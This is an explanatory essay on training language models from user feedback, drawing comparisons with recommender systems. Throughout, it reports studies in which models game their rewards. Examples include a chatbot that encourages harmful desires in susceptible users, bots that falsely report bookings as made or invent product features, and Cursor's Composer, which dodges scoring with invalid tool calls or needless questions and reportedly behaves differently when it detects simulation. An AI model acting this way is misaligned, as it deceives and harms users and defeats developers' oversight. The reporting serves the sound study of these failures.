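Meta has since done something similar on a larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested each of the eight versions released after the public launch against the previous one for seven days. Seven of the eight increased both how often people used the characters and how much they did with them, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively.

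Meta had millions of conversations but relied mainly on paid annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. Users' behavior was too noisy to be the main reward. The researchers predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes and whether a user would give a thumbs-up, but they used these predictions only to select training examples.

In the live test of version 12, engagement with the characters fell by 2.9%. The reward model had scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, an unusually high figure, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. Version 12 had learned to raise its reward model score rather than to satisfy users. Since then Meta has treated a rate above 65% as a warning sign, and the next three versions did better.

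The Chinese shopping site Taobao uses a language model to suggest searches on its homepage and updates the model daily with reinforcement learning on clicks. *AIGQ* (2026) reports that in a 30-day test, the whole system raised orders traced to the suggestions by 10.3% and seven-day retention by 3.7%. In a separate ten-day test, the daily updates themselves increased clicks.

In all of these live tests, training generated text on human reactions changed what people did, often by more than the fractions of a percent that recommender companies report for their refinements. The comparison favors the language models, though, because their products were new and had plenty of room to improve, and several of the measures cover only use of the feature itself. Only Chai reported whether users were still returning after a month, and none of the tests measured whether users were better off.

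### Replies for one susceptible person

A model that writes for one person at a time can treat people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about a harmful desire such as taking drugs or stealing. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but 2% gave them to responses that encouraged the desire.

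After a few rounds of training on the ratings, the chatbot encouraged the 2% of users and gave the rest proper advice. It told the two groups apart by background details suggesting that the user was gullible or dependent on the therapist. The effect persisted when the researchers replaced those hints with other details that distinguished the groups. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the trained chatbot looked no worse than the original, because such tests seldom resemble a conversation with one of the 2%.

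Two remedies helped only partly. Mixing in examples of safe behavior, even up to 75% of the training data, did not stop the chatbot from learning to encourage harmful desires. Having another model discard harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. But when the chatbot's task was to book travel, this filter only replaced one harmful behavior with another. The chatbot no longer learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, and instead learned to talk them out of their trips, which also avoided the bad rating for a failed booking.

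Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users so that some would rate harmful replies highly. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn through training to find such people if they exist, but not how many there are or how strongly real ratings would reward the same behavior. The training also optimized for outcomes only one or two turns ahead, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would do with a longer horizon.

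Recommenders can also target individuals, but only if suitable items exist and the person clicks on something revealing. A chatbot can ask questions and write an argument to suit the answers. Knowing a person's past behavior helps with prediction. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026), a small model trained on news clicks became 9.3 percentage points better at picking the headline a reader had chosen when it also saw the reader's last ten clicks. However, it was not significantly better than a general-purpose Claude model asked to answer as that reader. The paper warns that the same model could be used to write clickbait.

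### One author instead of millions

These studies support the view that generating content removes a limit on harm. A language model can produce outrage-provoking text before any publisher discovers that outrage is profitable, and a piece of writing can be worth producing without a large audience. Generation also makes moderation harder in one way. Deleting a video keeps anyone else on the platform from seeing it, but after a harmful reply is removed from one conversation, the model may write a different one in the next.

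A developer has far more control over its model than Facebook has over publishers. Facebook could show BuzzFeed's list to fewer people, but it couldn't edit the list or control the Polish party's tone. Meta can check every reply from its characters before a user sees it, change the model's instructions, or retrain the model. Its researchers tracked emoji, length and stock phrases to stop the model from gaining reward through style alone. Across the 15 versions, the share of replies that violated instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. A developer can also withdraw a bad version for everyone at once, as OpenAI did with a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

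Language models may not always adapt faster than publishers. Newspapers changed their headlines within three weeks of Facebook's announcement, while Meta took about nine months to release its eight versions. The bigger difference is that a new version of a model affects every reply it writes, whereas each publisher has to notice a ranking change and decide how to respond, and some won't respond at all.

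Control helps only if the developer finds the problem and wants to fix it. Facebook fully controlled its formula and still took two years to weaken one part of it. Meta noticed the problem with version 12 partly because engagement, which the company was trying to raise, fell. A version that increased engagement by encouraging 2% of users to harm themselves would have passed the same test. Catching it would require checks aimed at those users, and the experiment by Williams and colleagues suggests that general safety tests would not be enough.

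Some products combine the two arrangements. A language model that answers questions from web pages depends on outside authors, who can tailor their pages to it, as publishers did for Facebook. *CHASE* (2026) simulated this in six subject areas, with creators repeatedly revising their pages to rank well with a fixed language model. The features that helped a page rank became less closely tied to its quality. This was only a simulation, but it suggests that the developer of such a product would have to manage both what its model writes and other people's attempts to influence the model.

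Feeds of generated video could resemble either a conventional recommender or a chatbot. If users prompt the videos and a recommender ranks them, creators still learn what spreads, but production is much cheaper. If the platform generates each video for the person about to watch it, the platform is the author, and the case is closer to a chatbot. The live tests so far cover ads, chat and search suggestions, so they provide little evidence of how strongly people would respond to video made for them alone.

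The Facebook case is a poor guide to how long a known fault in a chatbot or writing assistant must last, but it is more useful for showing what happens when the fault raises the metric the company tracks.

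## How much feedback there is and what can replace waiting

Meta needed only seven days to see that engagement had fallen with version 12 of its character model, because so many people were using it. A developer whose customers are a few hundred wholesalers couldn't learn nearly as much in a week, or even in a quarter, because it sees far fewer separate results and each one takes longer to arrive.

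### Six thousand users or six hundred thousand

The number of users that a randomized comparison of two versions needs in each group is about

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

| Effect (standard deviations) | Users needed in each group |
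|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 0.005 | 630,000 |

Detecting an effect ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many people. A platform with hundreds of millions of users can run even the largest of these tests on a small share of its users.

Suppose that quarterly profit at similar wholesalers has a standard deviation of $10,000, and that better advice would add $500 on average. The developer would need 12,600 wholesalers in all to reliably detect this effect of 0.05 standard deviations. With only 200, it could reliably detect only gains of about $4,000 or more. If this quarter's profit has a correlation of 0.9 with last quarter's, adjusting for each firm's past results would cut the number needed by about four-fifths, but the developer would still need about 2,400 wholesalers.

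### Six learning cycles a year

A developer that releases a model, waits 60 days for the outcomes and then retrains can complete about six cycles a year, or four if the outcome is quarterly profit. A five-hour cycle, like the one Cursor has used for its coding tool, allows about 1,750 a year.

Delay doesn't reduce the amount of data, because the waiting periods can overlap. After the first 60 days, an audio app receives a new batch of 60-day outcomes every day. But each batch reflects recommendations the app made two months earlier. *Progressive Horizon Learning* (Yi, Zumwalt and colleagues, 2023) describes the consequences at Amazon, where some targets take months to arrive. Customers' tastes can change during the wait, so even a model that Amazon retrains every day never learns from up-to-date data. A new service also has to recommend something while it waits for its first outcomes, and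 it loses business if it uses a simple policy such as choosing at random.

Both problems are worse for a language model. The standard training update assumes that the current model, or a very recent version of it, wrote the answers. If a developer releases a new version every month, the 60-day outcomes are for answers written by a model two versions old. An app can also suggest a few podcasts at random, but users would not accept random advice on how much stock to hold.

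### A billion users and few resolved outcomes

The largest chatbots now have about a billion users each, but their developers often have no record of how things turned out for those users. Spotify's log shows whether a listener came back to a show on each of the following 59 days. One dataset its researchers used contains 8.77 million such histories for 400 podcasts, with a median of 5,800 per show. By contrast, when a user asks a chatbot about stock levels, the developer usually never learns what the user ordered or how the quarter went.

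Suppose that 1% of a billion users run a business, and 1% of those let the chatbot see their accounts. The developer would then have 100,000 profit figures a quarter. If it split the firms between two versions of the model, it could detect an effect as small as about 0.02 standard deviations. It could probably tell which version gave better advice overall, but it would still have little idea which pieces of advice had helped.

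The figures are also not fully independent, since hot spring weather affects every wholesaler at once. In a randomized comparison this mostly cancels out because it affects both groups, but the result may hold only for years with a hot spring. Similarly, the several forecasting tasks that Ye and colleagues built from each event did not give independent results.

There can also be more feedback than the number of users suggests. A single programmer may run a test suite thirty times in an afternoon, and each run gives a known outcome that a developer can attribute to a particular change in the code. A thousand programmers may therefore provide more useful training feedback than a million people who ask for business advice.

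### Updating a forecast as results arrive

Spotify's podcast score was built from 60-day listening, so the system gave a new show a standard estimate until it had a 60-day record. The solution in *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2026) relies on habits becoming visible gradually. For example, a listener who has returned on six of the first ten days will probably have a high total at day 60.

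A bandit is a problem in which a system repeatedly chooses among several options and sees the result only of the one it chose. The method works like this:

1. Engineers take old shows whose 60 days are over. They estimate how listening on each day varies between shows and between listeners, and how closely listening on one day is related to listening on another. This gives the system a starting belief about any new show.
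2. As people discover a new show, the system records each day who came back. It then updates its belief about all 60 days, including the ones that haven't happened yet.
3. It adds the days up to get a best estimate of the show's total, together with a margin of uncertainty.
4. For each recommendation, it draws one plausible total for every show and picks the show with the highest draw. An uncertain show sometimes gets a high draw, so the system tries it and learns more.

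How much this helps depends on how well the early days predict the total. Suppose average early listening and average final listening have a correlation of ρ across shows. Once a great many people have tried a new show, the early data reduces the variance of the belief about its final average by a fraction ρ². The typical error falls to 44% of its original size if ρ is 0.9, but only to 87% if ρ is 0.5.

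Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. They measure regret, which is the listening lost by not always recommending the best show, and show that

regret ≤ e^(−V) × (bound for a system that waits for final outcomes) + a small rounding term

V is the information that partial results add about a show's true average, beyond what the completed outcomes provide. If they add none, V is zero and the system does no better than one that waits. In the example above, before any final outcome has arrived, e^(−V) is √(1 − ρ²), or 0.44 when ρ is 0.9.

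The researchers then simulated the choice among 200 real podcasts by replaying recorded listening histories, and compared four systems:

- One used a fast proxy, whether the listener returned the next day. It never settled on the best shows and kept losing listening at a steady rate.
- One waited for the full 60 days. It did about as badly as the proxy until day 60 and then improved.
- One updated its belief daily and lost far less than either.
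- One saw every listener's full 60 days at once, which is impossible in practice. It did only slightly better than the system with daily updates.

In a more realistic version, a new show replaced one in the catalogue each day. A show was gone by the time its results came in, so waiting was no better than using the next-day proxy. Daily updating cut the loss by more than half. Spotify later tested a version of the method for two months in a system with hundreds of millions of users, and adopted it.

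Like surrogates, the method has the weakness of assuming that new shows behave like old ones. If autoplay inflated engagement in the early days, the system would be overconfident until data from later days corrected it. The method also depends heavily on old records. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the fitted starting belief with an uninformative one, the daily updates became almost useless, and the system did about as badly as the one that waited.

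This limits what a language-model developer can borrow from recommender systems. A wholesaler's results for a quarter also emerge gradually, through each restaurant's weekly orders, but interpreting those orders requires data from many completed quarters at similar firms. A language model has some general knowledge of how businesses lose customers, which might serve as a starting belief, but the podcast result suggests that a vague one won't be enough.

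Amazon's method also needs completed outcomes. Yi and colleagues train one network to predict retention after 1, 7, 14, 30 and 60 days, and exclude outcomes that haven't arrived yet from the training. The system makes recommendations using the longest period that has enough completed outcomes, for example 10,000, and for which its predictions pass a test. It therefore starts with short-term retention as a proxy and moves to longer periods as their outcomes arrive. The researchers also pretrained part of the network on years of customer behavior, which cut the data needed for a new task by roughly 90%. Language models start with far more pretraining than this, but a developer can't use it to find out how a particular piece of advice turned out.

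### A wholesaler that can be reset

Recommender builders could speed up their learning from real people, but they couldn't return a listener to an earlier date and suggest a different show. Some built simulators from their logs, which required a large log. A developer who trains an agent on software or in a simulated business can restart from the same point repeatedly.

SMB Bench, built by Bansal and colleagues, simulates a produce wholesaler. A model runs the buying desk for 90 simulated days, ordering 18 to 20 perishable products for walk-in shoppers and six restaurant and catering customers. It starts each morning in a new conversation, with only the business records and its own notes. It can look up sales, compare suppliers' offers and place orders. It can also turn on protection for a customer, so that the business covers any shortfall by buying locally at about 2.5 times the wholesale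 price.

Mistakes take time to show. When a shelf is empty, the records show low sales rather than unmet demand. Customers who receive 10% too little for three weeks cut their orders by two-thirds. Each of six businesses runs under three conditions: a normal quarter, a quarter in which customers react to shortfalls, and a quarter in which customers react and the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21. The three conditions look identical to the model on the first morning.

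Bansal and colleagues scored 859 runs by 16 leading models and compared them with three programs that use no language model.

| Buyer | Average profit per quarter |
|---|---|
| Program that knows the future | $16,923 |
| Program following an expert's practices | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, best of the other 13 models | $5,427 |
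| GPT-6 Luna, the lowest | −$8,667 |

The fixed rule orders enough from the cheapest supplier to cover booked orders, plus sales during the delivery time and another day and a half. Only three models earned more on average, and none beat it in every run. The comparison somewhat favors the rule, because its designers built in a correction for demand that goes unrecorded when shelves are empty, whereas the models had to work out that correction themselves.

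Many models recorded a problem and then didn't act on it. Customers reacted to shortfalls in 323 quarters. In 69 of these, models wrote down the connection between short deliveries and falling orders, but in only 12 did they protect all six customers within three days of writing it. When a model had forecast demand for a product in its notes, it usually stocked less than 60% of that forecast. Unlike Spotify, which can't rerun a listener's past with different recommendations, Bansal and colleagues could check whether this mattered by replaying some of the quarters with the orders that the models' notes had called for. Quarterly value rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

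### Training on one decision at a time

Bansal and colleagues first tried to train a model on a single skill, restocking onions after they had run out. They scored each morning's order immediately by comparing its estimated margin with the fixed rule's. The score rose, but profit over the full 90 days fell, and the improvement did not carry over to other stores.

The score left out how an order interacts with the rest of the business. Suppliers charge a delivery fee on small loads, so the cost of an order depends on what else is on the truck. Onions bought today take up storage, may be unsaleable next week, and use cash that the business may need to protect a restaurant. YouTube has a similar problem, because a video chosen for its clicks also affects what the viewer does for the rest of the session. But YouTube had to learn this from live users, while these researchers could simulate whole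 quarters and see the damage.

Copying good buyers failed in a different way. The researchers trained a model on 65,235 actions from the 44 most profitable runs, and it became much better at predicting what those buyers did next. But when it took over a business on day 60, it ended the run early with an error in 17 of 24 attempts and never beat the original buyer. The training records left out the reasoning behind the buyers' actions, which may explain why the model did poorly.

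### Training from saved mornings

The approach that worked better judged complete continuations of a quarter:

1. Take the record of a quarter that a leading model had already played in one of four training businesses, and choose a morning between day 60 and day 85.
2. Replay the record up to that morning, which restores the stock, cash, customers and notes exactly.
3. Have the model in training, Qwen3.8-27B, play from there to the end of the quarter four times. Chance events such as shoppers' demand follow the same random draws each time.
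4. Compare each final profit with what the original buyer earned in that quarter.

The reward is

R = 1 if the run finishes without an error and its profit beats the original buyer's, and 0 otherwise

The model then learns from each run in proportion to its advantage,

A = (R − R̄) / (R̄ + 0.000001)

where R̄ is the average reward of the four runs. If one run out of four wins, its advantage is +3 and each of the others gets −1. If two win, the winners get +1 and the losers −1. As in the standard method, the model learns nothing if all four rewards are the same.

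In one group that started from day 60, the original buyer had ended the quarter with a loss of $3,632. Two continuations lost less, $2,725 and $2,883, and received +1. Two others received −1, one that switched off customer protection and lost $3,725, and one that ran out of cash and lost $3,737. Each of those two missed the target by only about $100, but the all-or-nothing reward gave them the same −1 as it would have given a much larger loss.

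Training used 64 continuations, four from each of 16 mornings, and cost about $600. On seven mornings no run won and on one morning every run won, so only eight mornings provided a training signal. Each continuation covered only the last 5 to 30 days of a quarter. The reward included a deduction for lost future orders, so it reflected some damage beyond day 89. But the model never practiced making a decision in the first week and handling its consequences for three months.

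### Why punishing crashes produced more of them

Bansal and colleagues also tried a reward in dollars, which preserves the difference between a narrow failure and a severe one. Each run's advantage was its profit minus the average profit of the other three runs. A run that crashed, because of a badly formed command or an answer that exceeded the length limit, counted as a loss of about $65,000.

Suppose the original buyer lost $15,000, three continuations finish with losses of $20,000, and the fourth crashes. In thousands of dollars, the two methods give these advantages:

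| Run | Profit | Advantage with dollar reward | Advantage with win-or-lose reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes | −20 | +15 | 0 |
| Finishes | −20 | +15 | 0 |
| Finishes | −20 | +15 | 0 |
| Crashes | −65 | −45 | 0 |

With the dollar reward, one catastrophic run in a group of four makes three poor runs look excellent. In training, the runs that didn't crash in groups with a crash received an average advantage of about +15, including some that had done more than $3,000 worse than the original buyer. Some of these runs produced answers close to the length limit, so training encouraged long answers, which cause crashes. Over six updates, average length rose from about 4,200 to 10,500 tokens per answer, and the share of runs that finished fell from 100% to 50%.

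Over the first four updates, when both methods started from the same mornings, completion with the dollar reward fell to 69%, compared with 94% for the win-or-lose reward. Later updates started from earlier mornings, which leave more time for something to go wrong, and the two methods scaled the advantages differently. The crash penalty is therefore a likely but unproven explanation. The arithmetic does show that a large penalty can reward bad behavior if runs are scored only against each other.

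### What the training gained

The researchers tested the model on a sixth business they had kept out of all development. Over 12 quarters, the trained model lost an average of $4,495 and the untrained one lost $5,984. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so the data are compatible with the trained model doing anywhere from about $700 worse to $3,700 better. The number of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three to one, which could easily be chance. The change in behavior is clearer, as the untrained model switched off protection for customers 5.8 times per quarter and the trained one did so once.

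Detecting a gain of $1,489 reliably would take about 55 quarters for each version of the model. A real wholesaler would need almost 14 years to produce them. A simulator needs only computing time, but more runs of one simulated business only make the estimate for that business more precise. The result was less certain on the fifth business, which the researchers used to choose their settings. The trained model was $1,203 ahead there, but only because one untrained run crashed and was counted as a loss of $25,000. Among completed quarters, the untrained model was ahead by $859.

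Written instructions improved results more than training did. Researchers studied the records of the four training businesses and used them to write rules, such as protecting every customer from the first day. On the fifth business, better instructions took the untrained model from an average loss of $8,599 to a profit of $1,216, partly because it crashed less. Training then raised the profit to $2,419. So far, the simulator has helped more by producing records for people to learn from than by replacing those people.

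### How well anyone can simulate people

A copy of a program behaves exactly like the original, so an agent that fixes code can practice on something close to the real task. A business is harder to copy, but much of it follows known rules. For their simulator, Bansal and colleagues took demand patterns, prices and shelf lives from public data, and asked wholesalers to check how the work is done. They had to choose their own rule for how customers react to shortfalls. If real restaurants are more forgiving than this rule assumes, the training teaches a model to spend too much on protecting them from shortfalls. In the simulator's normal quarters, where customers don't react, keeping this protection lowered profit.

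A chatbot's environment consists almost entirely of the person using it. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how well language models simulate that person. They gave 451 people 165 airline and shop tasks, such as changing a booking, to complete with the same customer-service agent that the simulators used. They scored 31 simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely their behavior, their ratings and the agent's success rate matched the results from real people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

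The simulated users were too easy to serve. They gave all the relevant information at once, stayed polite, and changed course when the agent made a mistake instead of complaining. The agent therefore succeeded more often with them than with people, and the simulated users rated its work more highly than people did. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating users. Four models trained specifically to behave like users or other people did worse than the best general models.

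An agent's measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that the same agent's success rate changed by almost nine percentage points when only the simulator was switched from one version of Claude Sonnet to another, a larger difference than many reported improvements in agents.

Checking a simulator is also difficult. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as changing the user's goal, stopping early or approving broken work. Three existing sets of checks each detected only five or six of the ten. Their combined scores were higher for users told to accept broken work than for normal ones. An agent trained with such users would learn that broken work is rewarded.

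The researchers' own checks detected all ten faults, but their comparison of whole groups of users couldn't reliably detect the approval of broken work when half the simulated users had this fault. It also rated simulated users who stopped early as more realistic than the normal ones, because the normal ones talked for longer than real people do and stopping early hid this error. None of the six simulators the researchers tested against 351 real sessions was best on every measure.

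Training with simulated users can still help. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes UserRL, a system in which a mid-sized model practiced tasks such as travel planning with simulated users and came to outperform leading commercial models. Tests with real people confirmed the result. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained a simulator on human conversations and 13 realistic patterns of behavior. Agents that practiced with it did better than agents that practiced with GPT-5.5 playing the user, and the advantage held with nine other simulated users they hadn't trained with. Those nine were also language models, though, and may share the same faults.

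All of these simulations end when the conversation or the piece of work ends. Replacing a 60-day wait would be a much harder test for a simulator than being polite in the right places, because it would have to predict whether someone will still be using a product in two months, after trying other apps, taking a holiday and perhaps changing their mind.

### Rating advice after a simulated outcome

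A simulator may not need to be very accurate if it replaces something worse. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared two ways of training a shopping chatbot. Only the chatbot could see the products' features. In the ordinary method, a simulated customer rated the conversation as soon as it ended. In the other, which they call hindsight simulation, the customer chose a product and learned whether it met their requirement before giving the rating.

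With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. The chatbot learned to say a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and real value rose together. The researchers then tested both chatbots with 200 people. They scored each outcome as −1 if the purchase failed the customer's requirement, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

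| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have seen no difference between the two. The wholesaler makes the same mistake by rating advice before the restaurants have reacted. In this case, simulated outcomes largely corrected the mistake.

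Liang and colleagues explain that a chatbot can persuade a customer to expect a good result, but this doesn't change the simulated outcome, which depends on what the customer bought. Even an inaccurate simulator therefore removes the incentive to mislead. This seems right, but the chatbot can still exploit the simulator's errors. If the simulator overrates a product, the chatbot can earn more reward by steering customers toward it without lying.

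The shopping task was also an easy case for hindsight because the product table already contained the outcome. No table lists the restaurants that a wholesaler will lose as customers if it holds less stock, and a simulator that failed to predict those losses would also produce misleading ratings. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture chains of cause and effect over a long period.

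Simulation can therefore reduce how often a developer has to wait for slow outcomes, but it doesn't remove the need for them. Suppose a simulator predicts that a new version of a chatbot will raise the share of users who return after 60 days by 0.05 standard deviations. Checking this takes two months and two groups of 6,300 real users each, and in the meantime the developer can run hundreds of training cycles in the simulator. But the check covers only the version tested. The more the later cycles change the model's behavior, the less the result applies to it, and checking the changed model takes another two months.

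## What the optimizer can understand and exploit

Changes to ranking have mostly moved people's well-being and politics by a few hundredths of a standard deviation. This may be because reordering posts has little power over anyone, in which case longer horizons are not very worrying. But it may also be because the ranking systems were weak optimizers, trained to get the next click and not on what happened to the user afterwards. In that case, we can learn little from recommenders about a language model trained on what happens after 60 or 90 days.

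### How far ahead recommenders look

Most commercial rankers learn from immediate responses, and the exceptions usually learn from responses only a little later. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a trial of reinforcement learning on YouTube, which had about a billion users and a hundred million videos. The existing system scored each video by the immediate engagement it was likely to produce. The new one also counted expected engagement from later viewing, up to a maximum number of days. Maystre and colleagues interpret this as covering a single viewing session, which ends when the person leaves the app or returns to the home screen.

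Six years later, the baseline in *RecoMind* (2025) was still a ranker with a one-step horizon. Training on the whole session raised the number of videos watched by 8.9% and the number of "long watches" (over ten seconds) by 15.8%.

Spotify's podcast score counts only a listener's returns to the recommended show over the next 60 days. A show can therefore score higher by starting a habit, but not by changing what else the listener enjoys or making the listener easier to predict. Spotify assumed that one show doesn't affect listening to another. That assumption greatly reduced the data it needed, but also removed most of the reward for changing people.

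### When changing the user pays

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents a very small test for this kind of reward. In a version relabeled for a recommender, the system chooses each day between showing what the user likes now and showing something that changes the user's tastes. This version adds 1 to every reward to avoid negative numbers.

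| Reward today | User not yet changed | User changed yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| Show what the user likes now | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Show what changes the user | 0 | 1 |

Changing the user always lowers today's reward by 0.5 and raises tomorrow's by 1. Over two days, a system that serves the user's present tastes twice receives a total reward of 0.5 + 0.5γ, where γ is the discount factor on tomorrow's reward. A system that changes the user first and then serves the new tastes receives 0 + 1.5γ.

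| γ | Serve present tastes twice | Change the user first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.35 |

The second plan wins once γ is above 0.5. The exact threshold depends on the invented rewards, but a higher γ favors the second plan whatever the numbers are. With γ at 0, a system will never give up reward today to change someone.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three conditions that people often confuse. An incentive is present if changing users would raise the score. It is revealed if the training method would lead a sufficiently capable system to discover this. It is pursued if the system learns to change users. For a click predictor, the incentive to make users more predictable may be present but not revealed.

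Training a system with a short horizon doesn't guarantee that it will ignore the future. Krueger and colleagues trained systems with γ set to 0, and these almost always ignored future reward. They then added an outer loop that ran many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. With large groups, the surviving systems often gave up immediate reward for later reward, although no individual copy was trained to do so. The outer loop compared copies after their earlier choices had taken effect, so it favored those whose choices had increased their later reward.

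Recommender companies also have an outer loop, in which engineers keep the versions that do well in experiments. Changes that a version causes in its users have little time to improve its results in a two-week test, but plenty of time in a year-long holdout comparison. The long comparisons that a company needs to catch slow harm can therefore also reward a version for making its users more predictable, or for driving away those who were hard to predict.

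Krueger and colleagues tried to block this by rotating the copies among environments, so that one copy's investment benefited the next. This mostly worked in the small tests but not in a simulated news service, where showing an article raised a reader's interest in similar ones. There, the outer loop increased the drift in readers' interests only among systems that predicted clicks with more than 60% accuracy. It slightly reduced the drift among less accurate ones, so a weak optimizer can fail to exploit an incentive even when the outer loop reveals it.

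### What a longer horizon did in simulation

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared short and long horizons directly. Stuart Russell, whose warning about feed algorithms started the argument, co-wrote the paper. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes that the feed could satisfy more easily, and their choices were more predictable with some tastes than with others. The researchers scored each system by the users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

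| Recommender | Tastes at the time (engagement) | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system raised engagement by 31% but left users with a feed that they would have considered almost worthless by their earlier tastes. The short-horizon system shifted tastes in the same direction, but less strongly. The penalty fixed most of this, but it lowered engagement by 30% relative to the long-horizon system, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight.

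They also tested whether a company could detect the problem from its logs, without observing users' tastes directly. A model fitted to past choices ranked the systems in the right order but overestimated the unpenalized one, scoring it 1.28 by users' original tastes when the true score was −0.08.

None of this is evidence that deployed recommenders manipulate anyone. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate users, and they wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulation happens in practice.

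Experiments with real feeds limit the weak-optimizer explanation somewhat. Stray and colleagues designed feeds to change political attitudes and moved polarization only slightly, so a lack of trying can't be the whole reason that effects are small. Reordering other people's posts for a few months seems to be a weak way to change minds, even when that is the goal. But people designed those feeds by hand, with one design for everyone in a group, and a system that learned over years which posts shift which person might do better. The recommender record suggests how much a feed can do when nobody optimizes it over long periods, so it can't settle how much such a system could change attitudes.

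### Cursor trains on its own users

The best public account of a language model trained continuously on live users comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent called Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the method in March 2026:

1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer, and the editor records how users respond to its work.
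2. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. It updates the model's weights.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests to check that nothing has become much worse.
5. It releases the new version and starts again.

One cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the training data close to what the current model would write. Even so, Jackson and colleagues report that the signal is noisy and needs very large batches.

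In a randomized comparison using Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and don't say how long an edit had to survive to count. Cursor had earlier used live training on Tab, its autocomplete model. After that training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, which works out to about the same number of accepted suggestions with fewer interruptions.

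These are gains of the size that recommender engineers would recognize. The exploits were less familiar.

Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw away any example with an invalid call, which seems reasonable, since an invalid call is weak evidence of the quality of the code. Composer then learned to issue invalid calls when it was likely to fail the task, so that those failures were thrown away too.

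Suppose a good result earns +1, a bad one −1, and Composer succeeds at a certain kind of task 30% of the time. An honest attempt then averages −0.4, while a broken call incurs no penalty. At a success rate of 80%, an honest attempt averages +0.6, so a broken call is the better option only on hard tasks. Examples with broken calls were discarded, so they couldn't reward those calls directly. Training probably made honest attempts at hard tasks less likely because they kept failing, which made broken calls more likely by default. Cursor fixed the flaw by counting broken calls as negative examples.

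Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. An agent should ask when instructions are ambiguous, but beyond some point another question should lower its reward, and under Cursor's reward function it never did. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor was monitoring that share, noticed the decline, and changed the reward to stabilize it.

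Both flaws gave Composer a way to avoid being scored. A feed ranker would gain little from this, because it has to show something and the platform logs what happens next. Exploiting either flaw also depends on predicting which tasks are likely to go badly, which more capable models do better. A model doesn't need to reason about its reward to exploit them, because trial and error over billions of tokens is enough.

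### Whether real users catch the cheating

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every part of the system that collects and converts feedback can have a flaw. But they argue that live users make cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas people who are trying to get work done will object, so each attempt to exploit a flaw also helps expose it.

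In an interview on Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, said that the model can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in the simulation, trying tricks that raise its reward. Training on real sessions removes the difference between the two environments.

But Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, and in both of their examples it didn't. The reward favored asking an unnecessary question, even though anyone who had requested a change could see at once that the work wasn't done. Engineers found the problem by tracking a metric that wasn't part of the reward, and they could have tracked the same metric in a simulation.

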